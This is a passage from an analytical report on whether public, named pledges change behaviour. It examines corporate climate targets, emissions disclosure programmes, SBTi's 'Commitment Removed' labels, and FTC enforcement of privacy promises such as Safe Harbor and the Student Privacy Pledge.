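Japan's best-known climate pledge set a combined target for industry. In June 1997, six months before governments agreed the Kyoto Protocol, the Japan Business Federation, known as Keidanren, published a Voluntary Action Plan. It said that the industrial and energy sectors would "endeavor" to bring their carbon dioxide emissions in 2010 below the 1990 level. Keidanren later replaced 2010 with the average of the fiscal years 2008 to 2012. That average was 12.1 per cent below 1990, which Keidanren describes as far better than its original target. The change made almost no difference, since emissions in fiscal 2010 were 12.3 per cent below 1990.

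The target does not seem to have been demanding. The plan asked only for some reduction over twenty years, and Japan for Sustainability, an environmental information group, reports that the industries met it every year from fiscal 2000 to 2005. In fiscal 2005 their emissions were only 0.6 per cent below 1990, but production was 10.1 per cent higher, so emissions per unit of output had fallen appreciably.

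Most of the fall in emissions came afterwards. Japan for Sustainability gives emissions of 443 million tonnes for fiscal 2010, 5.3 per cent more than the year before. That implies about 421 million tonnes in fiscal 2009, roughly 17 per cent below 1990. Keidanren's own review attributes the long-term reduction to lower emissions per unit of output. But emissions hit this low during a worldwide recession and rebounded quickly, which suggests that the economy also helped the industries beat their target.

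The total also does not show how results varied by industry. In fiscal 2010, 24 of the 34 industries had lower emissions than in 1990, and ten did not. The industries' pledges also differed. Komiyama (2015), written by a director at Japan's economy ministry, explains that each industry chose whether to measure carbon dioxide, energy use, or either of these per unit of output. An industry that expected to grow could choose a measure that allowed its emissions to grow too.

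In its *Fact sheet of the Keidanren Voluntary Action Plan*, the Japanese climate campaign group Kiko Network objects that industries chose the measures that suited them and made no commitment to the government. It adds that Keidanren never disclosed how it set the target levels, and that Keidanren cited the plan when opposing stronger policies. The last objection is serious if true, because the plan would then have deprived Japan of some of the emissions reductions that a carbon tax or emissions trading might have produced.

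To make the plan credible, Keidanren set up an evaluation committee in 2002 that reviewed the industries' data, interviewed their representatives and recommended improvements each year, according to Keidanren (2006). Akimoto, Tokushige and colleagues (2015), at a Japanese research institute, credit the plan with an important contribution to Japan's performance under the Kyoto Protocol. The country promised a 6 per cent cut in emissions and achieved 8.4 per cent.

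These figures don't show what the industries would have emitted without the plan. A 2021 economic analysis that tried to separate the causes of the change found that the plan's contribution was limited. As the theory of free riding predicts, it found no reduction in emissions due to the plan in industries with low market concentration, where many companies share the market. It also found that targets for energy use per unit of output did not lead to significant reductions. So although Keidanren's pledge was always kept, there is only weak evidence that it bound anyone.

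### Emissions published plant by plant

From 2010 the US Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program required about 8,000 plants, each emitting at least 25,000 tonnes of greenhouse gases a year, to report their emissions. The EPA checked the figures and published them in a searchable online database. Companies made no pledges under the programme, and it did not require them to cut emissions, so any effect would come from company-level reporting alone.

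Yang, Muller and Liang (2021), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions*, studied the new programme's effect on power plants. These are a particularly informative case because the government already collected emissions figures for nearly every power plant, including those too small for the programme. The public could already obtain these figures, but they were hard to find, clean and compare. The programme therefore added little new information about power plants but made the existing information easier to use, which raised p, the chance that somebody would notice a dirty plant.

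Yang and colleagues used data on 2,055 plants from 2004 to 2018 to compare emission rates at covered and exempt plants before and after the programme began. The emission rate is the amount of carbon dioxide released per unit of electricity. It fell by about 7 per cent at covered plants relative to exempt ones, with other versions of the estimate ranging from just under 4 per cent to just over 10. The reduction was larger, at about 10 per cent, for plants owned by publicly traded companies, which suggests that investors were part of the audience.

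Much of the improvement seems to have come from changing fuel. After 2010, covered plants that burned coal or oil were much more likely than exempt ones to switch their main fuel, and gas releases far less carbon dioxide than coal for the same heat. Gas was also getting cheaper in these years. Yang and colleagues argue that cheap gas gave a coal plant just above the 25,000-tonne threshold no more reason to switch than a similar plant just below it. This is reasonable for plants near the threshold, but their main comparison includes plants of every size, and large coal plants may have had more to gain from cheap gas.

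Other studies Yang and colleagues cite had mixed results. Downar and colleagues found that British companies cut their emissions after the UK made carbon reporting compulsory, but Matisoff found that state reporting rules in the US had no effect on power plants. Delmas and colleagues found that older disclosure laws in the American electricity industry made clean companies cleaner but had little effect on dirty ones. The heavy users among the Los Angeles students, by contrast, responded to the posters. Muller (2024) nonetheless argues in *Public disclosure affects emission rates at fossil fuel-fired power plants* that disclosure laws are an overlooked and potentially powerful policy.

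The strongest sign that publicity mattered is that some companies seem to have worked around it. When an owner had both covered and exempt plants, emission rates fell at the covered plants and rose by 25 to 56 per cent at the exempt ones. Yang and colleagues interpret this as companies moving emissions to plants that the database didn't show. These rates measure emissions per unit of electricity, so the exempt plants became dirtier to run but did not necessarily run more. In Li and colleagues' study of garment factories, those under the heaviest press scrutiny likewise gave up some unpublished standards to improve on published ones.

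This shift probably undid only a small part of the improvement, measured in tonnes, because exempt plants are small. For example, if a company has four covered plants that emit 1 million tonnes each and one exempt plant that emits 20,000, and output is unchanged, a 7 per cent cut at the covered plants saves 280,000 tonnes, while a 56 per cent rise at the exempt plant adds about 11,000.

The shift is a bigger problem for the estimate, because the exempt plants are the comparison group and covered plants look better when exempt ones get worse. If emission rates fell by 3 per cent at covered plants and rose by 4 per cent at exempt ones, a difference-in-differences analysis would show an improvement of about 7 per cent. The true fall at covered plants could therefore be smaller than the estimate.

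A database organised by owner would remove much of the incentive to shift emissions. If the EPA had published each company's total emissions and electricity output across all its plants, large and small, moving emissions from a listed plant to an unlisted one would not have improved the company's figures.

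## Follow-up studies: what became of climate targets published under a company's name

Power plants in the American reporting programme had to publish their emissions whether or not their owners had promised to cut them. A company that sets a climate target, by contrast, usually makes a public promise, measures its own progress and decides whether to report the result. Many current targets run to 2030 or 2050, but researchers have traced the outcomes of a large group that fell due in 2020.

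### Targets that fell due in 2020

The main study is *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, by Jiang, Kim and Lu. It is the full account of Lu's research, which found press coverage of only 3 of the 88 missed targets. They used data from CDP, formerly the Carbon Disclosure Project, which surveys companies about their emissions on behalf of investors. They included only targets that ran for more than three years and covered more than 80 per cent of a company's direct emissions, or of the emissions from the electricity it bought. The 1,041 companies that remained accounted for about 5 per cent of the world's emissions and had promised an average cut of 24 per cent.

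Jiang and colleagues classified each target by the last survey in which the company mentioned it. They counted a target as achieved if the company reported that it had reached it by the end of 2020. They counted it as failed if the company was still reporting on it in the 2021 survey, which covers 2020, and had not reached it. They counted it as disappeared if the company had stopped mentioning it before that survey without having reached it. A company that announced a target in 2016, reported progress in 2017 and 2018 and then stopped mentioning it would fall into this group, which corresponds to lapsed pledges.

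| Outcome | Companies | Share | Issued a press release about the outcome | Press covered the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achieved | 633 | 60.8% | 12 | 48 |
| Failed | 88 | 8.5% | 0 | 3 |
| Disappeared | 320 | 30.7% | 0 | 0 |

The share of companies that met their targets is therefore 61 per cent if lapsed targets are included and 88 per cent (633 of 721) if they aren't. About one in eight of the companies that reported a result had missed their target, but nearly four in ten of all the companies had either missed it or not reported a result.

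The rules for sorting companies probably make the record look better than it was. A company with several targets counted as a success if it achieved one and failed none, even if another of its targets disappeared. Jiang and colleagues also left out companies that had stopped answering CDP's survey, reasoning that something else had probably happened to the business. They relied on companies' own reports of success, although they confirmed that companies in the failed group had cut their emissions more slowly.

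Some companies drop a target to replace it with a tougher one, so a target that disappears has not necessarily failed. To estimate how many would have missed, Jiang and colleagues looked at the companies that had promised to cut their total emissions and had since published figures for 2020. There were 117 of these, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability*, and about 63 per cent would have missed. If the same share applied to all 320, about 202 would have missed, bringing total misses to about 290 of 1,041, or 28 per cent instead of 8.5 per cent. This is a rough figure, since companies that promise to cut emissions per unit of output may behave differently.

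The pandemic explains few of the lapsed targets, since only 15 per cent of them disappeared in 2020. Companies whose targets lapsed had also been more likely to fall behind schedule in earlier years than companies that met theirs, which suggests that many stopped reporting when they saw they would miss them.

### Where companies kept more of their targets

Companies with above-average press coverage of their greenhouse gas emissions met their targets slightly more often than the others (64 per cent against 58 per cent). In countries with a freer press, 65 per cent of companies met their targets, against 54 per cent elsewhere. This fits the idea that publishing a company's name makes its pledge more binding only if people are watching. But the press writes most about large, well-known companies, which may have more money to spend on cutting emissions, so the gap linked to coverage could be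 a selection effect.

Targets appeared to fare worse in countries with compulsory environmental reporting, where 57 per cent of companies achieved them and 34 per cent let them disappear, compared with 71 and 22 per cent in countries without it. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies under pressure may prefer dropping a target to missing it in public, or that companies in countries without such rules may be claiming successes they didn't have. The first explanation would count against the rules and the second in their favour, but the data can't show which is right.

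The larger limitation is that the study has no unnamed comparison group. Every company in it had reported a target to CDP under its own name, so nobody knows how many of the same targets they would have met if they had set them in private, or if an industry association had set one target for all of them. The companies had also chosen to take part, and they were more valuable and had better environmental records than other companies that reported to CDP. The 61 per cent therefore measures how often this group kept its promises and can't be used to estimate the effect of naming.

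These named pledges may also not have been very public. Some companies ask CDP not to publish their answers. Lu told Columbia News Service that the researchers' agreement with CDP barred them from naming the companies whose targets had disappeared. A journalist who read the study would have had to identify those 320 companies independently. CDP has since closed a search page that gave the public access to a small number of responses.

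### How Finnair's target lapsed

The Columbia reporter did find an example, though the data agreement prevents anyone from confirming that it is one of the 320. In 2017 Finnair, Finland's national airline, announced that by 2020 it would emit 17 per cent less carbon dioxide per tonne-kilometre (one tonne of passengers or cargo flown one kilometre) than in 2013. Finnair could therefore meet the target while increasing its total emissions if traffic grew by more than about 20 per cent (1 ÷ 0.83 = 1.20).

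Finnair's *Sustainability Report 2019* called the target "unreachable" in the time left. It reported a reduction of 8.8 per cent so far and forecast 12 to 13 per cent by the end of 2020. The airline blamed its own rapid growth and a change to its schedule for replacing old aircraft. Finnair burned 247.7 grams of fuel per tonne-kilometre in 2017, the year it announced the target, and 249.3 grams in 2019, so its fuel efficiency had not improved. Its total fuel use rose by almost 10 per cent in 2019.

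In March 2020 Finnair announced two new targets: to halve its net emissions from the 2019 level by 2025 and to be carbon neutral by 2045. The trade press, including FlightGlobal, reported these along with a plan to invest €60 million in sustainability projects. The airline published no separate sustainability report for 2020, and the Columbia reporter found no mention of the 17 per cent target in that year's financial statements. Investors who had read the 2019 report knew that the airline expected to miss that target, but they never got a final figure.

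The replacements did not last either. Finnair reported that its emissions had already fallen below its 2025 target in 2020, because the pandemic had grounded its aircraft. In *The long road to carbon neutrality by 2045*, Finnair announced that it had "decided to let go" of that target. It was preparing to seek approval from the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), which requires airlines to cut emissions from their own flights, whereas the old target had relied heavily on paying for reductions elsewhere. Finnair has since replaced the 2045 goal with net zero by 2050.

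Finnair made each of these promises under its own name and gave a reason for most of the changes. Replacing a target that relied on offsets with one that requires real cuts may even have been an improvement. But no target has yet reached its due date with a published result, so no one has been able to say whether Finnair kept its word.

### What happened to companies that missed

Jiang and colleagues looked for four kinds of penalty for missing a target and found none that was significant. They checked whether share prices or trading volumes moved in the three days around the release of the results, whether shareholders filed more environmental proposals, whether press coverage became more negative, and whether two rating agencies lowered the company's environmental scores. For the last three, they used difference-in-differences, comparing companies that failed with companies that succeeded,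 before and after the results came out.

CDP gave investors the 2020 results on 11 October 2021, so they could have looked up any company that missed its target. This suggests that S in the inequality c < p × q × S was small for investors, and that the lack of press coverage was only part of the problem. Results were similar when Jiang and colleagues looked only at high-emitting industries, or left out the industries that the pandemic hit hardest. One exception was the rating agency MSCI, which did mark companies down for missing an unambitious target.

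These tests could still have missed real penalties. Only 88 companies failed, and the test of shareholder proposals covered only American companies, about 15 of which had failed. The search for press coverage may also have been too narrow, since it covered only articles with particular words in the headline, such as "emissions", "target" and "miss", and stopped at the end of 2021.

When companies announced targets, by contrast, press coverage of their environmental records became more favourable and both agencies raised their scores. The press covered 89 companies' announcements but only 51 companies' results, and nearly all of those results were successes. Share prices did not react to announcements either. If a company gets credit for announcing a target and faces little penalty for missing it, signing is attractive whether or not it intends to follow through, as it was for the dairies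 that were unlikely to be caught.

The press reported the failures of three companies, FedEx, Kraft Heinz and the clothing manufacturer Gildan Activewear. All three had admitted the failure in their own sustainability reports. Of the 88 companies that failed, 26 acknowledged it in some way, and only 16 used a word like "missed". The press covered none of the 62 that did not acknowledge failing. A company can therefore reduce its chance of exposure by not mentioning the result.

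What happened next suggests that more publicity would hurt companies. In the days around the news articles, shares in Kraft Heinz fell by 5.8 per cent and shares in FedEx by 4.2 per cent relative to what the wider market's movements predicted. Both companies received environmental shareholder proposals the following year. Two companies are far too few to show that the articles caused any of this, but if they did, the companies that suffered were the ones that had been honest. Air New Zealand also made the news by being open about scrapping its 2030 target in July 2024. ABC News' *Air New Zealand scraps its 2030 carbon emissions target* reports that the airline's chief executive cited delays in getting new aircraft and the price and scarcity of alternative fuels.

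### Targets that change before they fall due

Jiang and colleagues could study only companies that answered CDP's survey. *Voluntary Corporate Emission Targets in a Patchwork Policy Landscape* (Aldy, Toffel and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a database built from the public documents of 2,986 American listed companies. By 2024, about 1,000 of these had set an emissions target and 676 had promised net zero. In 2023, 58 per cent of the companies with targets were in the new database but not in CDP's. The gap was much smaller in the early 2010s, when companies were setting many of the 2020 targets, so it probably matters less for Jiang and colleagues' results than for later research.

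Of the companies that had announced at least one climate target, 83 per cent had revised a target before it fell due. About 15 per cent of the revisions made the target more ambitious, 42 per cent made it less ambitious and the rest left its ambition unchanged. PepsiCo, for example, weakened its target by moving its net-zero date from 2040 to 2050. If a company weakens a 2030 target in 2027, a keep rate calculated in 2030 will count only the weaker target, so it will look better than the company's record against its original promise.

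The electricity company Xcel Energy kept two climate targets until their deadlines and missed both. The first was to cut its emissions intensity by 7 per cent between 2004 and 2012. The second, set in 2015, was to bring its total emissions to 23 per cent below the 2005 level by 2017. In 2018 it promised a cut of 80 per cent by 2030. Aldy and colleagues established the misses from government data on individual power units, without relying on the company's own account, a check that outsiders can make in few industries.

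They also had a language model search the *Wall Street Journal*, the *New York Times* and *Barron's* from 2005 to 2023 for articles about companies' climate targets. The press had written about the environmental record of 374 of the companies, and at least 328 of those had a target, according to their own documents. The model found press coverage of a target for only 27 of them, or 8 per cent. It may have missed some, but the result suggests that the press didn't report most companies' targets, which makes it unlikely to notice a breach.

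A company can meet a climate target without the target having changed what it did. Suppose a company emits 100 tonnes and faces a carbon tax that makes it worth cutting to 70. If it then promises to cut to 70, it will keep its promise, but it would have made the cut anyway because of the tax. Aldy and colleagues found that companies often copy the internal carbon prices they use to judge investments from official ones. The semiconductor company GlobalFoundries based its price on Singapore's carbon tax, and the telecoms company Adtran based its price on Germany's. When a company's internal price is the same as the price it already has to pay, its target may not lead to any further cuts.

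Newer figures suggest that many targets due in 2030 are at risk of being missed. In *Emission Impossible*, Tonello reports research by the Conference Board, a business research group, on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Of the companies with a target for their direct emissions, 58 per cent had reported flat or rising emissions since 2021. Of those with a target for emissions from their supply chain and the use of their products, 62 per cent had. In a poll of sustainability executives, only 24 per cent were confident in most of their targets.

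The trend doesn't prove that these companies will miss their targets, since a company can make most of its cuts late by closing a plant or replacing equipment. The pandemic also kept emissions low in some industries in 2021, which makes later years look worse. Companies have done better on purchased electricity, but part of the improvement comes from how emissions are counted. Between 2021 and 2025, the median company's emissions from electricity fell by 39 per cent based on how the local grid generates power, and by 59 per cent after counting renewable energy contracts and certificates. NVIDIA and T-Mobile reported zero by the second measure in 2025 while still drawing power from grids that burn fossil fuels.

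### Whether an outside audit helps

About seven in ten S&P 500 companies had an outside firm check their figures for direct and electricity emissions in 2024. Tonello points out that these checks don't establish whether emissions are falling or a target is achievable. An auditor can confirm that a company emitted 1.2 million tonnes even if it had promised 1 million.

An audit might still change behaviour, as the outside certificates required by Responsible Care may have done. *A Dynamic, Survivorship Bias-Free View on Science-Based Targets* (Kaspereit, 2025) collects the findings of 20 studies of companies that had joined SBTi. In one of them, a 2024 working paper, Berg and colleagues found no evidence that setting a target with SBTi led to lower emissions once they allowed for whether a company had its emissions audited. Companies that obtained an audit went on to cut their emissions relative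 to their size by 3.3 per cent.

Other studies in the collection are more favourable to targets. Gehrke and colleagues found that companies with a science-based target had emissions 4 to 15 per cent lower. Bolton and Kacperczyk found that companies cut their emissions slightly after committing, and that those that committed had lower emissions to begin with. Auditing could explain the disagreement. If companies with approved targets are also more likely to hire an auditor, a study that ignores auditing will attribute the effects of both to the target. But the audit result has the same weakness, because a company that already plans to cut its emissions has more reason to pay someone to confirm it.

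### A scheme that began marking failures by name

SBTi changed its policy in a way that comes close to a test of naming. A company first commits in public to setting a target, and then has 24 months to submit one for approval. Until January 2023, SBTi deleted companies that missed this deadline from its online list. Since then, it has kept them on the list and marked them "Commitment Removed" (*Statement on the end of the Commitment Compliance Policy grace period*, 2023), so the list now also records some lapsed commitments.

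Companies that were already late had until 31 July 2023 to submit their targets. The press reported the first markings in August. edie's *Business giants named and shamed for flouting science-based targets pledges* counted more than 100 businesses, including Amazon, while Keating, in *'Commitment removed'*, counted over 60, including the mining company Vale and the retailer Kohl's. According to S&P Global, 5,734 companies had committed at about that time and 3,239 of them had approved targets, leaving roughly 2,500 without them. In March 2024 SBTi extended the policy to long-term targets. Stone, in *'Commitment removed'*, counted more than 200 affected companies by then, including Microsoft, Unilever and Procter & Gamble.

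This was much more publicity than any of the 320 lapsed targets received, probably because SBTi found the lapses itself and released them in a batch, so a journalist only had to read the list. That raises p in the inequality with almost no work from anyone outside the scheme.

The label is easy to misread because it marks a missed deadline for submitting a plan, not a failure to cut emissions. Microsoft had announced in 2020 that it would be carbon negative by 2030, and losing its status with SBTi did not cancel that promise. A company working on an ambitious target could get the label for running late, even though submitting a weak but acceptable target on time would have avoided it. SBTi allows companies to submit after the deadline and have the label removed.

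Nobody seems to have measured whether the label made companies more likely to submit on time. Kaspereit notes that researchers have studied why companies join but have hardly studied why they drop out, because the old deletions left no record. He rebuilt the history from monthly copies of the list in the Internet Archive, from September 2015 to September 2024. Someone using only the current list could miss up to a quarter of the companies that took part in the early years. SBTi did not restore those names when it changed the policy, and its *Commitment Compliance Policy* stated that companies it had already deleted would stay deleted.

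With that record, a researcher could compare how many companies met the deadline before and after February 2023. The comparison would have the same flaw as the Cambodian factory data, because the new rule applied to every company at once. Companies that joined later also had more time to learn what SBTi wanted. A better test might compare companies whose deadlines fell just before the change with those whose deadlines fell just after, though the six-month extension makes the two groups harder to separate.

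SBTi expected the label to work partly by discouraging companies that didn't mean to act, calling it "a major disincentive" to committing without following through. That would raise the share of pledges kept by changing which companies signed up. The scheme still grew. SBTi's *TrendTracker* (2026) reports that 12,353 companies had approved targets by the end of 2025, nearly four times as many as when the marking began. As with the factories in Vietnam, the prospect of exposure didn't empty the scheme, although it might have grown faster without the label.

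SBTi has kept the approach. It announced in *Upcoming changes to the SBTi Target Dashboard* (Frerichs, 2026) that from 24 September 2026 the list would carry new status labels with reasons attached, and its *Ten things companies need to know* confirms that "Commitment Removed" remains one of the three main categories. The list mainly records whether companies have set approved targets and where they are in the review process, so readers still have to look elsewhere to find out whether a company hit its target.

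### When signing attracts opponents

A published name identifies a company to people who might punish it for breaking its promise, but also to opponents who might go after it for making the promise. In the United States, those opponents now include the federal government.

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance is the clearest case. The United Nations convened it in 2021, and its members publicly pledged to cut the emissions from activities they finance to net zero by 2050. In 2022, Republican state attorneys general began investigating six of the largest American members. All six left in December 2024 and January 2025, around the time Donald Trump returned to office, and the Alliance closed in October 2025.

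The timing suggests that political pressure mattered, but it can't show how much. Lending to oil and gas companies is profitable, so a bank that regretted its pledge would have had a reason to leave anyway. A bank that left the Alliance could still keep its own climate targets.

The Alliance was more vulnerable than a set of separate promises because it was a joint pledge. Antitrust law is mainly concerned with agreements between competitors, so opponents could portray the pledge as banks agreeing to deny an industry credit. Antitrust concerns had also limited how far chemical companies could punish one another under Responsible Care. A bank that sets its own target under its own name is much less exposed to antitrust accusations, even if politicians dislike the target just as much.

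Some evidence suggests that bank commitments can matter while they last. Kaspereit cites a study by Kacperczyk and Peydró of banks that had committed to SBTi between 2015 and 2018, before the Alliance existed. High-emission companies that had borrowed from those banks later received less bank credit and reduced their debt and investment. Oil-state politicians would fear this effect, so a pledge that binds is probably more likely to attract opposition than one that doesn't.

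Aldy and colleagues raise the possibility that cutting emissions benefits a company more under a government that favours climate policy than under one that opposes it, but they leave this out of their model. The Trump administration dropped the national goal of net zero by 2050, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, signalled in May 2026 that it would rescind a rule requiring companies to disclose climate information. Many companies had adopted net-zero targets soon after the Biden administration announced the national goal, and Aldy and colleagues leave open whether these companies will now abandon their targets.

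Some companies are already blaming policy. The French oil company TotalEnergies said it would not go ahead with a net-zero plan because current policies were inadequate. Walmart expects to miss its 2025 target and pointed to the role of governments and others. Constellation Energy made its promise conditional from the start, committing to carbon-free power by 2040 "subject to policy support and technology advancements". Such a condition lets the company miss its target without breaking its promise, much as the trade groups in Climate VISION could blame the government for a missed goal.

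Quiet changes are harder to count. *Schrödinger's Net Zero Target* (Tatlow, 2026) describes companies that announce net-zero targets with great publicity and later quietly edit, narrow or abandon them. The Conference Board's polling found that few companies were pulling back on climate work outright, but many were becoming more selective about what they said in public. In the same research, 55 per cent of executives named cost and competition for capital as a likely reason to adjust or delay a target, while 45 per cent named changing regulation and disclosure rules. Financial pressure therefore seems to be a bigger threat to these targets than politics, although executives may prefer to give a financial reason.

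The number of companies with a published target has held up better than these accounts might suggest. In 2025, 84 per cent of S&P 500 companies disclosed one. In the broader Russell 3000 index, 34 per cent did, a share that had changed little since 2022.

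## Legal cases: when a named promise can be enforced

Companies that missed their climate targets faced few consequences, partly because almost nobody who could punish them was checking. In the United States, a regulator can sometimes act against a company that breaks a public promise, because the company may have deceived its customers.

### How a broken promise becomes deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the FTC Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive" business practices. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement on deception, a company must have said, left out or done something that is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably. The point must also be material, meaning that it probably affects what consumers decide about a product. The policy statement's examples of deception include failing to perform promised services.

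Suppose Alder Dairies prints on its cartons that it recycles all the water in its plants, and it doesn't. Some shoppers buy its milk because of that claim, so the FTC can check the claim against what the plants do and bring a case. If only the trade association had said that dairies recycle their water, the FTC would have no statement by Alder to challenge, unless Alder had repeated the claim in its own advertising. A pledge for 2030 is harder to enforce than a claim about the present, because a company can miss a target it meant to reach. The FTC would probably have to show that the pledge was misleading when Alder made it, for example because Alder had no plan for keeping it.

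The FTC's powers also don't cover some of the companies whose pledges matter most. Ramirez (2017), who then chaired the FTC, lists banks, airlines and most non-profit organisations among the exceptions. The FTC could not have acted against banks that broke their Net-Zero Banking Alliance pledges, however publicly they made them. The Department of Transportation has similar powers over airlines.

Penalties for a first breach are usually light. The FTC tends to settle for a consent order, in which the company agrees to stop and accepts conditions. If the company later breaks the order, the FTC can seek fines. Google, Facebook and Myspace accepted twenty-year orders that required privacy programmes and regular independent assessments. According to Ramirez, Google then paid $22.5 million in 2012 to resolve allegations that it had violated its order. Twitter paid $150 million for violating an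 earlier order, about $1 for each customer affected. In the inequality c < p × q × S, S is small for a first breach and much larger for a second.

The FTC still brings such cases. In March 2026 it proposed a settlement with the dating site OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas over allegations that OkCupid had shared users' personal information with an unrelated AI company, contrary to its own privacy policy. According to *FTC OkCupid Settlement* (2026), a summary by the law firm Venable, the proposed order, unlike many earlier ones, would not require a continuing compliance programme.

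### Official lists of companies that promised privacy

The longest record of enforcement against named promises is in privacy. European law restricts the transfer of personal data to countries with weaker protection. Three successive schemes have let American companies receive such data if they publicly promise to protect it: Safe Harbor (from 2000), Privacy Shield (from 2016) and the Data Privacy Framework (from 2023). Each has had an official public list of participants.

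The FTC's *Privacy Shield and Safe Harbor Enforcement* lists 65 cases up to 2023, 39 under Safe Harbor and 26 under Privacy Shield. Ramirez reports that 36 of the 39 Safe Harbor cases concerned false claims of certification. The other three, against Google, Facebook and Myspace, alleged that the company had broken the privacy principles.

The Privacy Shield cases were more mixed. The FTC (2023) told the British government that its complaints against Twitter, CafePress and the fertility app Flo alleged violations of the principles. Lanois, in *Keeping your shield up*, adds the data-centre operator RagingWire, which the FTC accused of misdescribing its participation and failing to meet the scheme's requirements. With these, at least seven of the 65 cases went beyond membership, so at most 58 (89 per cent) were about membership alone. Swift (2020), in *Trans-Atlantic criticism of US Privacy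 Shield enforcement could prompt changes*, found that the targets were often small companies that had made procedural mistakes.

An investigator can check a claim of membership in a few minutes by comparing the company's website with the official list, but has to look inside the company to find out what it does with people's data. The lists therefore raised p mainly for false claims of membership.

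Even for that breach, p seems to have stayed low. Connolly (2008), in *The US Safe Harbor*, reports a review by the consultancy Galexia of every organisation on the Safe Harbor list and others that falsely claimed to be on it. Galexia repeated the count twice, and Connolly (2013), in *EU/US Safe Harbor*, gave the results to a European Parliament committee.

| Year of count | Organisations falsely claiming membership | FTC cases about false claims before the next count or the end of the scheme |
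|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 206 | 7, all begun in 2009 |
| 2010 | 331 | 0 |
| 2013 | 427 | 29, in 2014 and 2015 |

The FTC's seven cases equal 3.4 per cent of the 206 false claims, about the same as the share of missed climate targets that drew press coverage. The 29 later cases equal 6.8 per cent of the 427. These are rough percentages because the FTC did not necessarily choose its cases from Galexia's count. Connolly says that giving the authorities the list of offenders had little effect on overall compliance. He also complains that the first six companies were small and faced no real sanction, while household names were making the same false claims.

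The review also tested whether genuine members met the scheme's rules. The list had 1,597 entries, but only 1,109 current members remained after Galexia removed duplicates and lapsed certifications. Of those, 348 (31 per cent) met the basic requirements. Galexia checked only one of the seven principles, on enforcement and complaints, so full compliance was probably lower still. Many members had no accessible privacy policy, or had one that didn't mention Safe Harbor. These companies could escape FTC action altogether, because the FTC needs a public promise to compare with a company's conduct.

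By 2013 more than 90 per cent of members had a public privacy policy. Listing companies by name and outside scrutiny may have improved the practices that outsiders could easily see. But over 30 per cent of members didn't tell customers who would handle a complaint, and 461 members had chosen the American Arbitration Association, which charged $4,500 for a dispute that didn't involve money.

The FTC charged Directors Desk and other companies in 2009 but did not pursue a clear breach of this kind by Directors Desk. The company had failed to name its complaints body, which was also the American Arbitration Association. Galexia's *FTC enforcement against false Safe Harbor claims* (2010) reports Connolly's objection. The FTC replied that it had received no complaints from the EU and had no proof that the companies had broken the principles.

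In 2023, the FTC told the British government that it expected to shift its focus to substantive violations, leaving the Department of Commerce to run the official list and deal with membership claims. A company that leaves the program can't simply abandon its promises. Under the *EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework Principles*, it may face enforcement if it keeps claiming to participate after its removal. In a Privacy Shield case against EmpiriStat, which had let its certification lapse, the FTC required the company to keep protecting the data it had collected as a member, or to return or delete it.

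### The Student Privacy Pledge

The Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, and a software trade association created the Student Privacy Pledge in 2014 for companies that sell technology to schools. The pledge was privately run, but its organisers wrote it with the FTC in mind. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Student Privacy Pledge* (2025) describes it as voluntary, public and legally enforceable. Nearly 500 companies signed its roughly dozen commitments on how they would collect, use and share students' data.

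The organisers could also remove a signatory, and they first did so in August 2022, according to THE Journal's *Illuminate Education Booted from Student Privacy Pledge* (2022). Illuminate Education, which makes software for tracking attendance and grades, had suffered a data breach. Future of Privacy Forum's *FPF Drops Illuminate Education from Student Privacy Pledge* (2022) reports that the company would not say whether it had encrypted all student data. The Forum removed the company from the list and referred the case to the FTC and the attorneys general of California and New York.

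More than three years later, in November 2025, Illuminate agreed to pay $5.1 million in penalties to California, Connecticut and New York. Regulatory Oversight's *Key Takeaways From California, Connecticut, and New York's $5.1M Settlement* (2025) lists the states' allegations, most of which concerned poor security, such as leaving former employees' logins active. The states also alleged that Illuminate claimed to comply with the pledge after the organisers had dropped the company. The pledge therefore gave the states another false statement to allege, but they could also use student privacy laws. The Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Enters into Settlement in First Action* (2025) describes the case as the first under Connecticut's student privacy law.

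The FTC followed in December 2025. According to the FTC, a hacker used the login of someone who had left Illuminate three and a half years earlier and reached the records of 10.1 million students. The FTC based its claim of broken promises on the company's website and its contracts with schools, where Illuminate had promised to encrypt data. EPIC (2026), a privacy campaign group, lists unfairly poor security first in its summary of the complaint's counts. A practice that does people substantial harm they can't reasonably avoid can be unfair even when the company has promised nothing.

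The Student Privacy Pledge probably did little to make breaches easier to detect. The Future of Privacy Forum also removed PowerSchool, another school software company, but its *FPF Removes PowerSchool from Student Privacy Pledge* shows that this too followed a data breach the press had already reported. Ferrari's *FPF's 2020 Student Privacy Pledge* (2021), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that loopholes in the text gave schools and parents false assurance.

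The Future of Privacy Forum retired the pledge on 25 April 2025. It explained that more than 40 states had passed student privacy laws, which often went further and applied to companies whether or not they had signed. Mollenkamp (2025), in *Edtech's 'Privacy Pledge' Is Going Away*, also describes the pledge as a product of the industry's early days, before many states had such laws. The pledge may have been a useful stopgap, but ending it created a problem for enforcement. Companies remain legally bound for data they collected while they were signatories, yet the organisers promised to keep the list of signatories public only until 31 July 2025. A parent who finds a breach later may struggle to prove that the company ever signed.

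### A privacy seal whose holders did worse

TRUSTe sold companies a seal that certified their privacy practices. A website seal is an especially visible form of named pledge because customers see it when deciding whether to hand over their details.

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, compared sites with and without the TRUSTe seal among about half a million of the most popular websites. He used data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software tested sites for junk email and unwanted advertising programs, among other things. Of the 924 sites with the seal, 50 (5.4 per cent) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 per cent of the others. The gap remained when he allowed for popularity and type of site, and when he looked only at sites that offered downloads or asked for an email address.

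Edelman attributes this to selection. A dubious site gains a lot from looking respectable, and TRUSTe made that easy by relying largely on applicants' own descriptions of their practices. TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and decided that none required a member to change anything. The share of untrustworthy sites among its members also rose, from none of 28 in January 1998 to 3.4 per cent of 1,554 in January 2006, though Edelman had to judge past members by their current behaviour.

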